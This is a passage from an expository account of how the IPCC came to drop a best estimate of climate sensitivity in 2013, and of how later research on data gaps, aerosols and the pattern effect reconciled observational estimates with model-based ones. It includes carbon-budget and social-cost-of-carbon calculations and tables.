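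Delegates spent much more time on the slow warming of the previous fifteen years, which was getting wide media attention. At the request of the United States, the authors calculated the trend for fifteen-year periods with different starting years. The world had warmed by 0.13°C per decade in the period beginning in 1995, 0.14°C in the one beginning in 1996, and only 0.07°C in the one beginning in 1997. Starting one year later could therefore halve the trend, a problem with short periods that the IPCC had warned about in Box 12.2. Saudi Arabia also secured a statement that some models had overestimated the recent warming. The next morning Germany and the United Kingdom said that the meeting had ignored their objections, but the text stayed.

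Delegates at the meeting also restored a central value for the carbon budget, one of the quantities that had lost it. The draft text gave a single limit, about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, for a likely chance of keeping warming from carbon dioxide below 2°C. Some delegates worried that a single limit would sound like a policy recommendation, so they agreed on three, for chances of more than 33%, 50% and 66%.

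To calculate the carbon budgets, the authors needed a full probability distribution for TCRE, so they assumed a normal distribution with 0.8 and 2.5°C one standard deviation either side of the mean. That puts the mean at 1.65°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and dividing 2°C by it gives the published budget of about 1,210 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying below 2°C. The mean lies within the 1.5 to 2.0°C range that the authors had called the best estimate in the second-order draft, but the IPCC did not present it as a best estimate.

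The working group's session closed on the morning of 27 September, after accepting the long report without discussion. The IPCC's *Changes to the Underlying Scientific-Technical Assessment* (2013), a list of adjustments to the chapters from the same day, has no entry on climate sensitivity. A longer list from the IPCC (2014), dated 30 January, includes a new paragraph in the Technical Summary explaining the lack of a best estimate. The detailed explanation was therefore added after the June draft, and most likely after Stockholm.

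The June draft already contained the conflict between models and observed warming, so the explanation was not an afterthought, even though it came late. Because it came late, governments received no full statement of the reasons before they approved the summary. The published Box 12.2 never mentions the missing best estimate. These documents also don't show who first proposed removing the 3°C, whether some authors wanted to keep it, or whether they considered an alternative such as two central values, one for each kind of evidence.

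### The reasons in the Technical Summary

In the added paragraph, the IPCC gave four reasons. First, as in the footnote, the lines of evidence and studies did not agree on a best estimate. Second, scientists better understood the uncertainties in estimates from observed warming. Third, the most likely value in those estimates depended on uncertainties in observations and models, on natural variability and on the prior. Fourth, studies defined "best estimate" and "most likely value" differently.

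Only the first two reasons were new in 2013. More studies were finding low central values, and different kinds of evidence disagreed more clearly than they had in 2007. The IPCC already knew in 2007 that results depended on researchers' starting assumptions, and it gave a best estimate of 3°C anyway. Natural variability was not new either, although the slow warming since the late 1990s had made it more prominent.

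The differences in definition mattered but were easier to settle. In the earlier example of a lopsided distribution, the most probable ECS was about 0.6°C below the median. The choice of definition alone therefore produced a difference about half as large as the gap between the 2.0°C of Otto and colleagues and the model mean of 3.2°C. The IPCC could have chosen one definition, such as the median, and converted each study's results where possible. This would have made the disagreement easier to measure, but would not have removed it.

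The explanation covers only ECS. For TCR, the IPCC wrote that the ranges from observed warming and from models agreed well, which had increased its confidence in projections for the twenty-first century. Yet the draft's 1.8°C is missing from the published box, and the IPCC gave no reason for removing it. A possible reason is in the energy-budget table, where the data of Otto and colleagues imply a TCR of about 1.3°C. That is near the bottom of the CMIP5 model range of 1.2 to 2.4°C, which has a midpoint of 1.8°C. The centres therefore differed for TCR as well, by about 0.5°C, compared with 1.2°C for ECS.

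## How governments and researchers coped without a central value, 2013 to 2017

Officials cannot calculate directly with a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. An analyst needs a complete probability distribution to estimate the chance that a given quantity of carbon will warm the world by less than 2°C, or the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Every distribution has a centre, so central values stayed in use after 2013. The US government kept the one it had taken from the IPCC's 2007 report, the modeller behind a leading economic model chose a slightly lower one, and the IPCC relied on one in the same volume in which it withheld a best estimate.

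### The IPCC's carbon budgets

The IPCC's three budgets for keeping warming from carbon dioxide below 2°C all follow from its assumed bell curve for TCRE, which has a mean of 1.65°C and a standard deviation of 0.85°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Warming equals TCRE times the carbon emitted, and the curve gives a 66% chance that TCRE is below 2.00°C. Dividing the 2°C limit by that value gives a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes for a 66% chance of success. The same calculation reproduces the other two budgets.

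| Chance of staying below 2°C | Distance from the mean (standard deviations) | TCRE at that point (°C) | Calculated budget (billion tonnes of carbon) | Published budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | −0.44 | 1.28 | 1,567 | 1,570 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.65 | 1,212 | 1,210 |
| 66% | +0.41 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The IPCC noted that a carbon budget calculated from a best estimate would have only about an even chance of keeping warming below the target, and that better odds require a smaller budget. Governments that wanted those better odds therefore needed the width of the distribution as well as its centre. But the centre affects every row of the table, and the IPCC introduced it in brackets, as an assumption about the distribution's shape.

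The carbon budgets depend on the shape chosen for the curve. This bell curve puts about 2.6% of the probability below zero, where emitting carbon would cool the planet. A lopsided curve with the same likely range, in which the logarithm of TCRE follows a bell curve, has a median of 1.41°C and gives budgets of about 1,820, 1,410 and 1,120 billion tonnes. The 50% budget would then be 200 billion tonnes larger, or about twenty years of emissions at the 2013 rate.

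The IPCC also published smaller budgets that allow for other greenhouse gases and aerosols. These were 900, 820 and 790 billion tonnes for chances of 33%, 50% and 66%. The gap between the largest and smallest is 110 billion tonnes, compared with 570 billion in the budgets for carbon dioxide alone, so the second set looks five times as precise. The IPCC calculated the smaller budgets by counting how many climate models stayed below 2°C under a single high-emissions scenario. It acknowledged that this method left out the constraints from observations and any uncertainty that the models did not sample. These budgets rested on models alone, even though the IPCC's sensitivity assessment had declined to choose between models and observed warming.

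Two scientists who co-wrote the same chapter used different budgets on the day the summary came out. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to IPCC AR5*, Tim Johns of the Met Office said the world had already used half or more of a budget of about 1,000 billion tonnes, while Matthew Collins of the University of Exeter said it had used more than two thirds of what it could emit. The IPCC estimated emissions up to 2011 at 515 billion tonnes, which is 52% of 1,000 billion and 65% of 790 billion, so each statement roughly matches one of the published budgets.

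Emission pathways raised the same problem, because calling a pathway "likely" to stay below a temperature limit requires a distribution of climate responses. The IPCC cited an analysis of 193 published pathways that had used a simple climate model to identify those likely to keep warming below 2°C. These had emissions equivalent to 31 to 46 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020, compared with a median of 48 billion in 2010. The analysis dates from 2010 and 2011, so its distribution was older than AR5. The IPCC's 2014 mitigation volume also grouped pathways by their chance of staying below temperature limits, which required a complete distribution.

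### The US social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. The National Academies' *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016) describes how the US government calculated it. Federal agencies use the figure to compare the costs and benefits of regulations such as fuel economy standards. They had a legal reason to use one, because in 2007 a federal appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule that put no value on lower emissions.

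An interagency working group published its main estimates in February 2010, using the same distribution for ECS in three economic models, DICE, PAGE and FUND. For each of five scenarios of economic growth and emissions, it drew 10,000 random sets of values for the uncertain quantities and ran each model on every set. It then averaged the resulting 150,000 damage estimates for each of three discount rates, which determine how much future damage counts today.

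The working group took the shape of its ECS distribution from the scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, who assumed a bell curve for the strength of the feedbacks. It then fitted the distribution to the IPCC's 2007 assessment. According to a critic's testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee, the result had a median of 3.0°C, with a 5% chance of a value below 1.72°C and a 5% chance of one above 7.14°C.

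AR5 did not change this distribution. The working group had updated its estimates in May 2013, four months before the IPCC approved the new summary, but only to adopt newer versions of the three models. Knappenberger and Michaels (2015), critics writing for the Cato Institute, quoted the group's statement that the update did not revisit ECS. In November 2013 the White House budget office invited comments on the method, including the treatment of climate sensitivity. It received 140 distinct submissions and more than 39,000 form letters. The government kept its estimates for the time being and announced that it would ask the National Academies for advice (Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon, *Response to Comments*, 2015).

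The Academies advised against a near-term update just to match AR5. They argued that ECS was only one of many inputs and that, for warming within a century, it mattered less than TCR, TCRE and how quickly temperature responds to a pulse of emissions. They suggested that the government build one climate component for all three models and test it on those measures too. Maureen Cropper, a reviewer in the Environmental Protection Agency's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), wrote that the agency's new estimates had adopted all of the Academies' short-term recommendations.

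The old distribution was also compatible with AR5. Rebuilding the curve from its published percentiles, with the government's cut-off at 10°C, puts about 78% of the probability between 1.5 and 4.5°C and about 9% above 6°C. AR5 put at least 66% in that range and less than 10% above 6°C. Officials could therefore keep a median of 3.0°C without contradicting anything the IPCC had published about ECS. If the IPCC had given a best estimate of 2.5°C, that median would have plainly conflicted with it.

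Knappenberger and Michaels argued that mainstream science now supported a lower most likely ECS than the government's, with narrower uncertainty. The testimony to the House committee put the average median of twenty recent estimates at 2.0°C, with a 5% chance of exceeding 3.5°C. Adopting those figures would have nearly ruled out the top third of the range the IPCC still considered likely.

The default ECS in DICE changed less, falling from 3.2 to 2.9°C in the October 2013 version, according to Lewis (2016). This did not affect the government's estimates, because the working group ran DICE with its own ECS distribution.

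The Academies also warned that the average cost over many random draws of the inputs can differ from the cost calculated with each input at its average. Even an agreed central value for ECS is therefore not enough to calculate expected damage, because the uncertainty around it adds to the cost.

### Whether a lower bound was good news

Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Climate sensitivity uncertainty*, applied this reasoning to the IPCC's decisions of 2013. Lowering the bottom of the range from 2 to 1.5°C made mild warming more plausible but also widened the uncertainty, and dropping the best estimate of 3°C removed a reason to expect a moderate outcome. Freeman and colleagues concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, both changes may well be bad news for society's wellbeing.

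The argument that uncertainty makes climate change more damaging depends on damage rising faster than temperature. Suppose, as an invented example, that damage grows with the square of warming. Warming of exactly 3°C then causes 9 units of damage. An even chance of 1.5°C or 4.5°C has the same average warming but causes either 2.25 or 20.25 units of damage, an average of 11.25. The uncertainty adds 25% to the expected damage, so a planner should be willing to pay more to avoid the gamble than to avoid a certain 3°C. In *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty*, Wagner and Zeckhauser added that the lopsided distribution of ECS increases the expected damage further.

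That example compares certainty with a gamble, but the IPCC replaced one uncertain range with another. To test the argument on the actual ranges, one can fit each with a lopsided curve in which the logarithm of ECS follows a bell curve, with 17% of the probability below the range and 17% above it. The median is 3.0°C for the 2007 range of 2 to 4.5°C, the same as the IPCC's best estimate that year, and 2.6°C for the 2013 range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. The table shows the expected damage from doubled carbon dioxide for each curve, in arbitrary units.

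| Damage grows in proportion to | Expected damage, 2007 range | Expected damage, 2013 range | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| warming | 3.28 | 3.07 | −7% |
| the square of warming | 12.9 | 13.1 | +1% |
| the cube of warming | 60.9 | 77.9 | +28% |

The new range is good news if damage is proportional to warming, roughly neutral if it grows with the square of warming, and clearly bad if it grows with the cube. A risk-averse planner would reach the break-even point with a less steep damage curve, because large losses count for more than their money value.

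The result also depends on an assumption about the upper tail. With this type of curve, lowering the bottom of the range while holding the top fixed also raises the chance of an ECS above 6°C, from 5% to 7%. The IPCC reported no such increase, and it had lowered the bottom of the range because of studies that pointed to low sensitivity. If those studies only moved probability from higher values to lower ones, expected damage would fall for any damage function that rises with temperature, no matter how cautious the planner.

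The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, cited the paper as an extreme case of turning every finding into an argument for more climate policy. The criticism is unfair, because the paper's reasoning leads to good news under some assumptions and bad news under others. But readers of AR5 could not tell which assumptions applied, because the IPCC had not said how the probability had moved within its range.

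### The public dispute

Critics were particularly interested in the omission. Pearce observed on the day the summary came out that most climate sceptics accept the greenhouse effect, and that sensitivity explains how they can still doubt the severity of warming. In early 2014 the American climate scientist Judith Curry called the missing best estimate significant and read it as a sign of greater uncertainty and a tendency towards lower values. She noted that 11 of 19 observational studies had ranges extending below 1.5°C. That count gives little indication of what the best estimate should be, since a study with a best estimate of 3°C can also have a range extending below 1.5°C.

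The most detailed criticism came in March 2014 from Nicholas Lewis, a former financier who had turned to climate research, and the Dutch science writer Marcel Crok. The Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group sceptical of climate policy, published their report, whose title accused the IPCC of hiding good news. They proposed best estimates of 1.75°C for ECS and 1.35°C for TCR, based on observed warming. They complained that the summary had mentioned the missing best estimate only in a footnote, and that the slightly longer explanation came months later. In their view, the IPCC should have written that observations pointed to about 2°C or slightly less and models to about 3°C or slightly more. Both had reviewed drafts of AR5 and said they had asked for separate ranges for the two kinds of evidence.

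IPCC authors replied the same day. Piers Forster wrote in *Comments on the GWPF climate sensitivity report* that the IPCC had made no value judgement between methods, whereas Lewis and Crok had favoured one. Forster, who had helped develop the methods they relied on, warned that short and incomplete temperature records made it hard to have much confidence in any single best estimate. This is a fair objection to choosing 1.75°C, but it does not answer the request for two central values, which would not have required judging which method was better.

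Other scientists questioned how much the difference mattered. Forster calculated that even Lewis and Crok's best estimates implied about 3°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100 if emissions kept rising. Myles Allen of the University of Oxford, another IPCC author, told Pidcock (2014, *Scientists challenge climate skeptic claims that UN panel overestimates warming*) that a TCR 25% lower would delay the warming expected by 2050 to the early 2060s. A rough check supports this. At three quarters of the speed, 36 years of steady warming from 2014 would take 48 years, ending in 2062. Allen added that Lewis's full uncertainty range for TCR, 0.9 to 2.5°C, was almost the same as the models' range of 1.1 to 2.6°C.

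A lower central value would barely change the date at which the world reaches a given temperature, but it would considerably increase how much carbon countries could still emit. If TCRE were also 25% lower, with a mean of 1.24°C, the 50% budget would rise from 1,210 to about 1,620 billion tonnes. After subtracting the 515 billion emitted by 2011, the remainder would grow from about 700 to 1,100 billion tonnes, an increase of more than half.

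Some scientists thought policymakers didn't need a central value. Ted Shepherd, of the University of Reading, told the Science Media Centre that they needed the upper and lower bounds, the worst and best cases. Those bounds are enough for a government deciding whether to act at all, but not for an agency that has to put a price on a tonne of carbon dioxide. In the same collection of comments, his colleague Richard Allan still described values of around 3°C as the middle of the range and explained them by known feedbacks.

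The charge that the IPCC hid evidence is too strong, because it described the conflict in its Technical Summary and in Box 12.2. The complaint about brevity is better founded. The footnote in the Summary for Policymakers mentioned a lack of agreement without giving its direction, so an official who read only that document could not learn that observations implied a lower sensitivity than models did.

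### The House of Commons inquiry

The House of Commons Energy and Climate Change Committee examined AR5 and heard both sides on 28 January 2014. Its *Oral evidence* (2014) records that Allen told the MPs he had belonged to the internal group that decided to lower the bottom of the ECS range. He defended the change as an honest account of the evidence. He said ranges should be expected to wobble as knowledge changes, because "this is not a ratchet". He also thought ECS received far more attention than it deserved, and that TCR was more relevant to policy.

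Lewis told the committee that the centres of the model range and of the observational estimates now differed substantially, and that the IPCC had failed to make this clear. He suspected that its authors had noticed the problem too late, after building much of the report around model projections. When the chair asked whether the scientists had presented a distorted picture, however, Lewis conceded that the uncertainty ranges were wide enough for the model and observational estimates to be statistically consistent. Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, responded to Lewis in an email to the news site RTCC (2014), repeating the IPCC's point that observational estimates also require models.

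The Conservative MP Peter Lilley also complained that the summary did not make clear that its near-term projection departed from the models. The models projected 0.48 to 1.15°C of warming for the years up to 2035, but the IPCC had lowered this to 0.3 to 0.7°C, partly because recent warming had been slower than in the models. The summary gave the lower range. Allen replied that the authors had thought it misleading to give prominence to 1.15°C of warming, which they did not expect. The authors had therefore used their judgement to weigh conflicting evidence and publish a single result for near-term warming, but had declined to do the same for a best estimate of ECS.

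The committee reported in July. According to the UK Parliament's *IPCC processes and conclusions robust* (2014), the MPs found no reason to doubt the credibility of the science or the integrity of the scientists. They recommended that the IPCC recruit a small team of people from outside climate science to observe the review throughout and attend the plenary sessions. Such observers might have recorded how the 3°C estimate disappeared between the drafts. The announcement does not mention climate sensitivity, although the MPs had questioned witnesses about it at length.

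Two members, Lilley and the Labour MP Graham Stringer, dissented. In a statement reported by The Register (2014), they accepted the greenhouse effect but stressed the great uncertainties that remained. Scientists had criticised Lewis and Crok's report because it was not peer reviewed. That September, Lewis (2014) responded in *The implications for climate sensitivity of AR5 forcing and heat uptake estimates* by announcing a peer-reviewed paper with Curry that estimated sensitivity from the IPCC's own figures for forcing and ocean heat uptake.

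## Why the lines of evidence disagreed and how they were reconciled, 2013 to 2020

In September 2014, Lewis announced a paper with Curry that widened the gap between estimates that had led the IPCC to withhold a best estimate. Lewis and Curry applied the energy-budget method to the IPCC's figures for forcing and heat uptake, comparing periods with similar volcanic activity so that eruptions would not distort the result. Their median ECS was 1.6°C, below the 2.0°C of the energy-budget studies that AR5 cited and half the CMIP5 average of 3.2°C.

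Over the next six years climate scientists re-examined every input to the method, including its assumption that the Earth sheds the same amount of extra energy for each degree of warming, wherever the warming occurs. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined a corrected reading of the warming record with evidence from past climates and from the physics of feedbacks. Its central value was 3.1°C.

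### The slow warming after 1998

The slow warming after 1998 took up much of the Stockholm meeting, but it explains little of the gap. Fasullo (2014), in *Challenges in Constraining Climate Sensitivity*, reasoned that low sensitivity could account for the slowdown only if the planet had begun to shed more energy, which would have shrunk its energy imbalance. Ocean measurements showed no sign of this, as the top 2,000 metres gained heat at a nearly constant rate through the 1990s and 2000s. In the later years, the uppermost layers warmed little while the water below them warmed quickly, so the heat had gone deeper.

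Fasullo also compared 28 runs of a single climate model that differed only through natural variability. The model's ECS was 4.1°C, higher than most. The ten runs with the most surface cooling between 2000 and 2010 had an energy imbalance no smaller than that of the ten with the most warming. A model with high sensitivity can therefore produce a decade of slow surface warming.

The energy-budget method compares periods more than a century apart, so a slow decade affects it only slightly. Lewis (2018), in *Impact of recent forcing and ocean heat uptake data*, got very similar results using four pairs of start and end periods and concluded that the slow warming had made little difference. Sherwood and colleagues estimated from climate models that natural variability typically changes the measured warming by about 0.08°C, or 8% of the 1.03°C they used.

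### Gaps in the record and mixed measurements

The definitions of ECS and TCR use near-surface air temperature. HadCRUT4, the British temperature record that Otto and colleagues used for their estimate, combines air temperatures over land and sea ice with water temperatures over the open ocean. It also has gaps, especially near the poles, where warming is fastest. The mix and the gaps both lower the measured warming. In climate models, air over the ocean warms faster than the water beneath it, and where sea ice retreats, the record switches from air to water temperatures.

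Richardson, Cowtan and colleagues (2016), in *Reconciled climate response estimates from climate models and the energy budget*, measured the effect by processing simulated temperatures in the same way as observed ones. Between 1861–1880 and 2000–2009, the CMIP5 models warmed by a median of 0.93°C in global air temperature. When the researchers sampled the models only where HadCRUT4 has data, and combined air and water temperatures in the same way, the figure fell to 0.73°C. The warming in HadCRUT4 was slightly greater, at 0.75°C.

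Richardson and colleagues put the median bias at 24%, of which about 15 percentage points came from the gaps and 9 from the mixing. Correcting for it raised the estimate of TCR from 1.34 to 1.66°C, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 3.3°C. They did not calculate ECS, but observed warming is a factor in both formulas, so the same percentage correction applies. It raises the 2.0°C estimate of Otto and colleagues to about 2.5°C.

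Lewis objected in 2016 that the 24% came entirely from model simulations and that the bias was small according to observations. The correction for the gaps can be checked independently, because Cowtan and Way had published a version of HadCRUT4 that fills them in statistically. When Lewis and Curry used it in 2018, their ECS rose from 1.50 to 1.66°C, or 11%, which is not far from the 15 points estimated from the models. But for the mixing, Richardson and colleagues acknowledged that scientists still needed other measurements of air and water over the oceans to test the models' predictions.

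### Aerosols

New work on aerosols made the energy-budget estimates less certain but had no clear effect on their centre. Sherwood and colleagues took their aerosol figures from a 2020 review by Bellouin and colleagues, using only the part that does not infer aerosol cooling from the observed warming. This avoided the circular reasoning that had troubled the AR5 draft. The 90% range for aerosol forcing was −3.15 to −0.37 W/m². Total forcing, including aerosols, had a median of 1.83 W/m² and a 90% range from just below zero to 2.71 W/m².

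A total forcing near zero would imply a very high sensitivity. If aerosols had no effect, however, ECS could be as low as 1.2°C. Before any correction for the pattern effect, an ECS of 2.5°C fitted the record best. With a uniform prior up to 20°C, the 90% range runs from 2.0 to 16.1°C.

Other revisions lowered the estimates. New calculations increased the forcing from methane by about a quarter, and a higher total forcing means that a lower ECS fits the observed warming. This was one of the main reasons Lewis and Curry's 2018 values were about 10% lower than their 2015 values on the same temperature record. Lewis and Curry also weakened the strong end of the aerosol forcing range from −1.9 to −1.7 W/m², whereas Bellouin and colleagues made it much stronger.

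Researchers can narrow the range by using where and when warming occurred, as well as how much, because aerosols and greenhouse gases left different patterns. One such analysis described by Sherwood and colleagues had a median of 2.1°C and a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1°C. Skeie and colleagues, whose earlier work had missed the IPCC's deadline, published a separate estimate in 2018 with a mean of 2.0°C. Sherwood and colleagues accepted that such results count against the strongest aerosol cooling, but still used the wider range because it required fewer assumptions about where and when aerosols had acted. Their warming record therefore only weakly constrains the upper limit of ECS.

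### The pattern effect

The Earth's heat loss depends on where the surface warms. Stevens and colleagues named this the pattern effect in 2016, although modellers had known since the 1990s that simulated sensitivity tends to increase as the climate approaches equilibrium.

In the western tropical Pacific, where the water is warmest, air rises and carries heat upwards. When this region warms, it heats the upper air across the whole tropics, and that air radiates more energy to space. The warm upper air also acts as a lid over the cooler water of the eastern Pacific, which encourages low clouds that reflect sunlight. In the east, air sinks, so extra warmth stays near the surface, weakens the lid and thins the low clouds. The planet therefore sheds more energy per degree of global warming when the warming is concentrated in the west than when it is concentrated in the east. It also sheds relatively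 little when the warming is concentrated near the poles.

Since about 1980 the western Pacific has warmed, while the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean around Antarctica have warmed little. Cold water rising from the deep ocean delays warming in both regions, and natural swings in the Pacific have probably added to the contrast. Aerosols, volcanic eruptions and ozone loss may also have contributed. In climate models, the lagging regions eventually catch up and then warm more than their surroundings. If the real ocean behaves the same way, the Earth has recently been shedding more energy per degree of warming than it will in the long run, and the feedback parameter inferred from the historical record is too large.

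The estimate of Otto and colleagues implies a feedback parameter of about 1.73 W/m² per °C, given a forcing of 3.44 W/m² for doubled carbon dioxide. Sherwood and colleagues assessed the correction at 0.5 W/m² per °C. Subtracting it leaves 1.23, and 3.44 ÷ 1.23 gives an ECS of 2.8°C. The next table repeats the calculation for other proposed corrections.

| Reduction in the feedback parameter (W/m² per °C) | Origin of the figure | Resulting ECS (°C) |
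|---|---|---|
| 0 | no correction; bottom of the 90% range of Sherwood and colleagues | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | Lewis and Curry's method, from models that simulate their own oceans | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | broader set of models that simulate their own oceans | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | central value of Sherwood and colleagues | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | average of models supplied with observed sea temperatures | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | top of the 90% range of Sherwood and colleagues | 4.7 |

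The correction is uncertain by 0.5 in either direction, but its lower end takes 0.8°C off the central ECS result, while its upper end adds 1.9°C.

Estimates of the correction's size differ because researchers use models in two ways. In the first, they let the simulated ocean and atmosphere respond to rising carbon dioxide and compare the feedbacks early and late in the run, which gives a small correction of 0.1 to 0.2. But the simulated oceans mostly follow the models' long-term pattern from the start and do not reproduce the lag in the real Pacific, so the comparison may miss much of the effect.

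The alternative is to supply a model's atmosphere with the observed sea temperatures and sea ice. Andrews and colleagues (2018) collected all the existing runs of this kind, from six models built at four modelling centres. Analysed in the same way as the historical record, the runs gave sensitivities of 1.6 to 2.1°C, about the same as the energy-budget studies. The same models gave 2.4 to 4.6°C when modellers quadrupled the carbon dioxide. This is the best evidence that both sets of estimates can follow from the same climate, since models with high sensitivity give low estimates when their oceans warm in the observed pattern.

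The average correction in these runs was 0.6, with a spread from 0.3 to 1.0. Sherwood and colleagues reduced the central value to 0.5 and widened the range to leave more room for a small effect. They were cautious because the runs came from only six models, which had not been chosen to represent the full range of possibilities, and because researchers had not fully explored how much the result depends on the dataset of sea temperatures. They also noted that the correction could be too small, since comparisons with satellite measurements from 2000 to 2018 suggested that the models may understate how strongly clouds respond to the pattern.

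The long-term pattern of warming is a more serious weakness, because it also comes from models. Lewis argued in September 2018 that if models simulate natural variability realistically, natural swings cannot explain a major part of the effect. The cause might instead be errors in the modelled response to past forcing, or in the sea-temperature data. Sherwood and colleagues agreed that the models could not reproduce the observed pattern in the Pacific and the Southern Ocean. As well as models, they relied on reconstructions of past climates, which indicate that the eastern Pacific eventually warms more than the west. They noted that the Southern Ocean may take hundreds of years or more to catch up.

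The direction of the correction is therefore much better established than its size. The corrections also compound. If the 24% correction for gaps and mixing is applied first, the warming estimated by Otto and colleagues rises to 0.93°C and the feedback parameter falls to 1.40. Subtracting 0.5 from that leaves 0.90, which gives an ECS of 3.8°C. The subtraction now raises the ECS by 1.4°C, compared with 0.8°C when it is applied to the original estimate.

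### Lewis and Curry's reply and its critics

Lewis and Curry published a second paper in 2018 that used data up to 2016 and answered most of these criticisms. They preferred to compare 1869–1882 with 2007–2016 because that pair gave the largest change in forcing.

| Lewis and Curry's estimate | ECS (°C) | TCR (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 paper | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2018, with HadCRUT4 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 2018, with gaps filled in | 1.66 | 1.33 |
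| 2018, also allowing feedbacks to change over time | 1.76 | not given |

The last estimate of ECS had a 90% range of 1.2 to 3.1°C. Lewis reported that more than half of 31 CMIP5 models had an ECS above that range, and concluded that these models were inconsistent with the observed warming. He expected future warming to be only 55 to 70% of the average warming the models projected.

Applying the later pattern correction would not have brought these figures up to 3°C. Lewis and Curry used a forcing of about 3.8 W/m² for doubled carbon dioxide, so their 1.66°C implies a feedback parameter of about 2.3. Subtracting the correction of 0.5 gives an ECS of 2.1°C. A correction of fixed size has less effect when the parameter is large, so much of the gap between Lewis and Curry and their critics came from the different forcing and warming values they used in the formula.

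Cowtan and Jacobs (2020), in *Comment on "The Impact of Recent Forcing and Ocean Heat Uptake Data"*, questioned the observed warming. They calculated the factor by which the average warming in CMIP5 models must be multiplied to match observations, so a factor below 1 means the models warmed faster. For sea temperatures, the factor was 0.81 when they compared 1861–1880 with 1998–2017, and 1.05 when they started from 1901–1920 instead. The factors were 0.92 and 1.21 when they used the models' water temperatures rather than their air temperatures. Over land, observed temperatures rose faster than the models' in every comparison.

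Cowtan and Jacobs suspected problems in the early ocean data. Sailors used to measure sea temperature from buckets of water, and the samples became cooler when poorly insulated canvas buckets replaced wooden ones. Scientists who compile the records correct for this in different ways. Cowtan and Jacobs recommended using the whole record because a short early window depends heavily on those corrections. From 1861 to 2017, the like-for-like figure for the ocean was 1.03. They concluded that the data then available could not establish that the models had warmed too fast.

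Lewis's four pairs of periods agreed with one another, but this comparison shows that other reasonable choices of period give different results. It is limited evidence against a low ECS, because a start in 1901–1920 comes soon after the change of buckets and may overstate the observed warming as easily as an earlier start understates it. The comparison also tests how fast the models warmed, and a model with a high ECS can match past warming if it also has strong aerosol cooling.

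### Why independent evidence narrows a range

By the late 2010s, scientists could explain why estimates from the warming record were low, but they still had to combine that record with other evidence. Bayesian methods do this by multiplying the prior probability of each possible value of ECS by its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if that value were true. Researchers then rescale the products to add up to 100%.

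In this invented example, ECS can only be a whole number of degrees from 1 to 6, and all six values are equally probable at the start. Two lines of evidence, A and B, give probability distributions that overlap but differ in shape. The table shows the probability of each value in per cent.

| ECS (°C) | A alone | B alone | A and B, independent | A and B, with a possible shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
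| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 11 | 23 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 59 | 31 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 22 | 30 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For 3°C, the product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The products for all six values add up to 0.27, so 3°C has a probability of 0.16 ÷ 0.27, or 59%, compared with 40% from each line alone. 2°C fits A fairly well but B badly, and 5°C fits neither well, so both become less likely relative to 3°C.

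In the last column, A and B are no longer independent. Researchers used the same climate model to interpret both, and that model is equally likely to be right, to make both results 1°C too low, or to make both 1°C too high. The probability of 3°C falls to 31%, lower than for either line alone, and 2 and 4°C are again serious possibilities. Multiplying the probabilities had counted the agreement between A and B as confirmation, though a shared error could have produced it.

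Sherwood and colleagues compared this to taking a temperature, where a second thermometer of a different kind reduces the error but rereading the first one does not.

They also rejected the requirement that lines of evidence have similar centres before they can be combined. If one line shows that sensitivity is above 3°C and another shows that it is between 0 and 4°C, their centres differ widely, but together they place it between 3 and 4°C. This argument weakens the IPCC's first reason for omitting a best estimate in 2013, the lack of agreement on values, but does not address its concern about bias. A formal combination in 2013 would probably have included the uncorrected estimate of 2.0°C, which later corrections raised by 0.8°C or more.

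### The joint assessment

The assessment began outside the IPCC, in the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates climate research internationally. The programme had made clouds, circulation and climate sensitivity one of its "grand challenges", and held a workshop at Ringberg Castle in Germany in 2015. The assessment that followed had 25 authors, including specialists in clouds, the temperature record and past climates. Forster, who had answered Lewis and Crok in 2014, helped lead the part on observed warming. The team also included Annan and Hargreaves, who had criticised uniform priors. Three reviewers for the journal and nine for the programme commented on the manuscript, and the team thanked Lewis for discussions and an unpublished paper.

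Sherwood and colleagues took their strategy from Stevens and colleagues (2016), who had proposed asking what would have to be true for the sensitivity to be very low or very high. Stevens and colleagues called each such account a storyline, and readers can weigh these storylines without accepting any of the statistics. Sherwood and colleagues found that an ECS of 1.5°C or less would require mistakes in all three lines of evidence at once. Clouds would have to dampen warming, which neither satellites nor detailed simulations indicate. Aerosols would need to have cooled the planet very little, or the uneven warming of the oceans would have to be largely permanent. Past climates would need to have changed less than the geological evidence suggests, or to have responded quite differently from today's. An ECS above 4.5°C would require smaller errors in the opposite direction.

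The team needed one quantity that all the evidence could constrain, and they chose effective sensitivity. To calculate it, modellers quadruple carbon dioxide at once, simulate the climate for 150 years, extend the trend to the point where the energy imbalance would vanish, and convert the result to warming per doubling. Effective sensitivity is easier to compute than full ECS and closely tracks the warming that models project for this century. Full ECS is about 6% higher on average in models, with an uncertainty of 20% either way.

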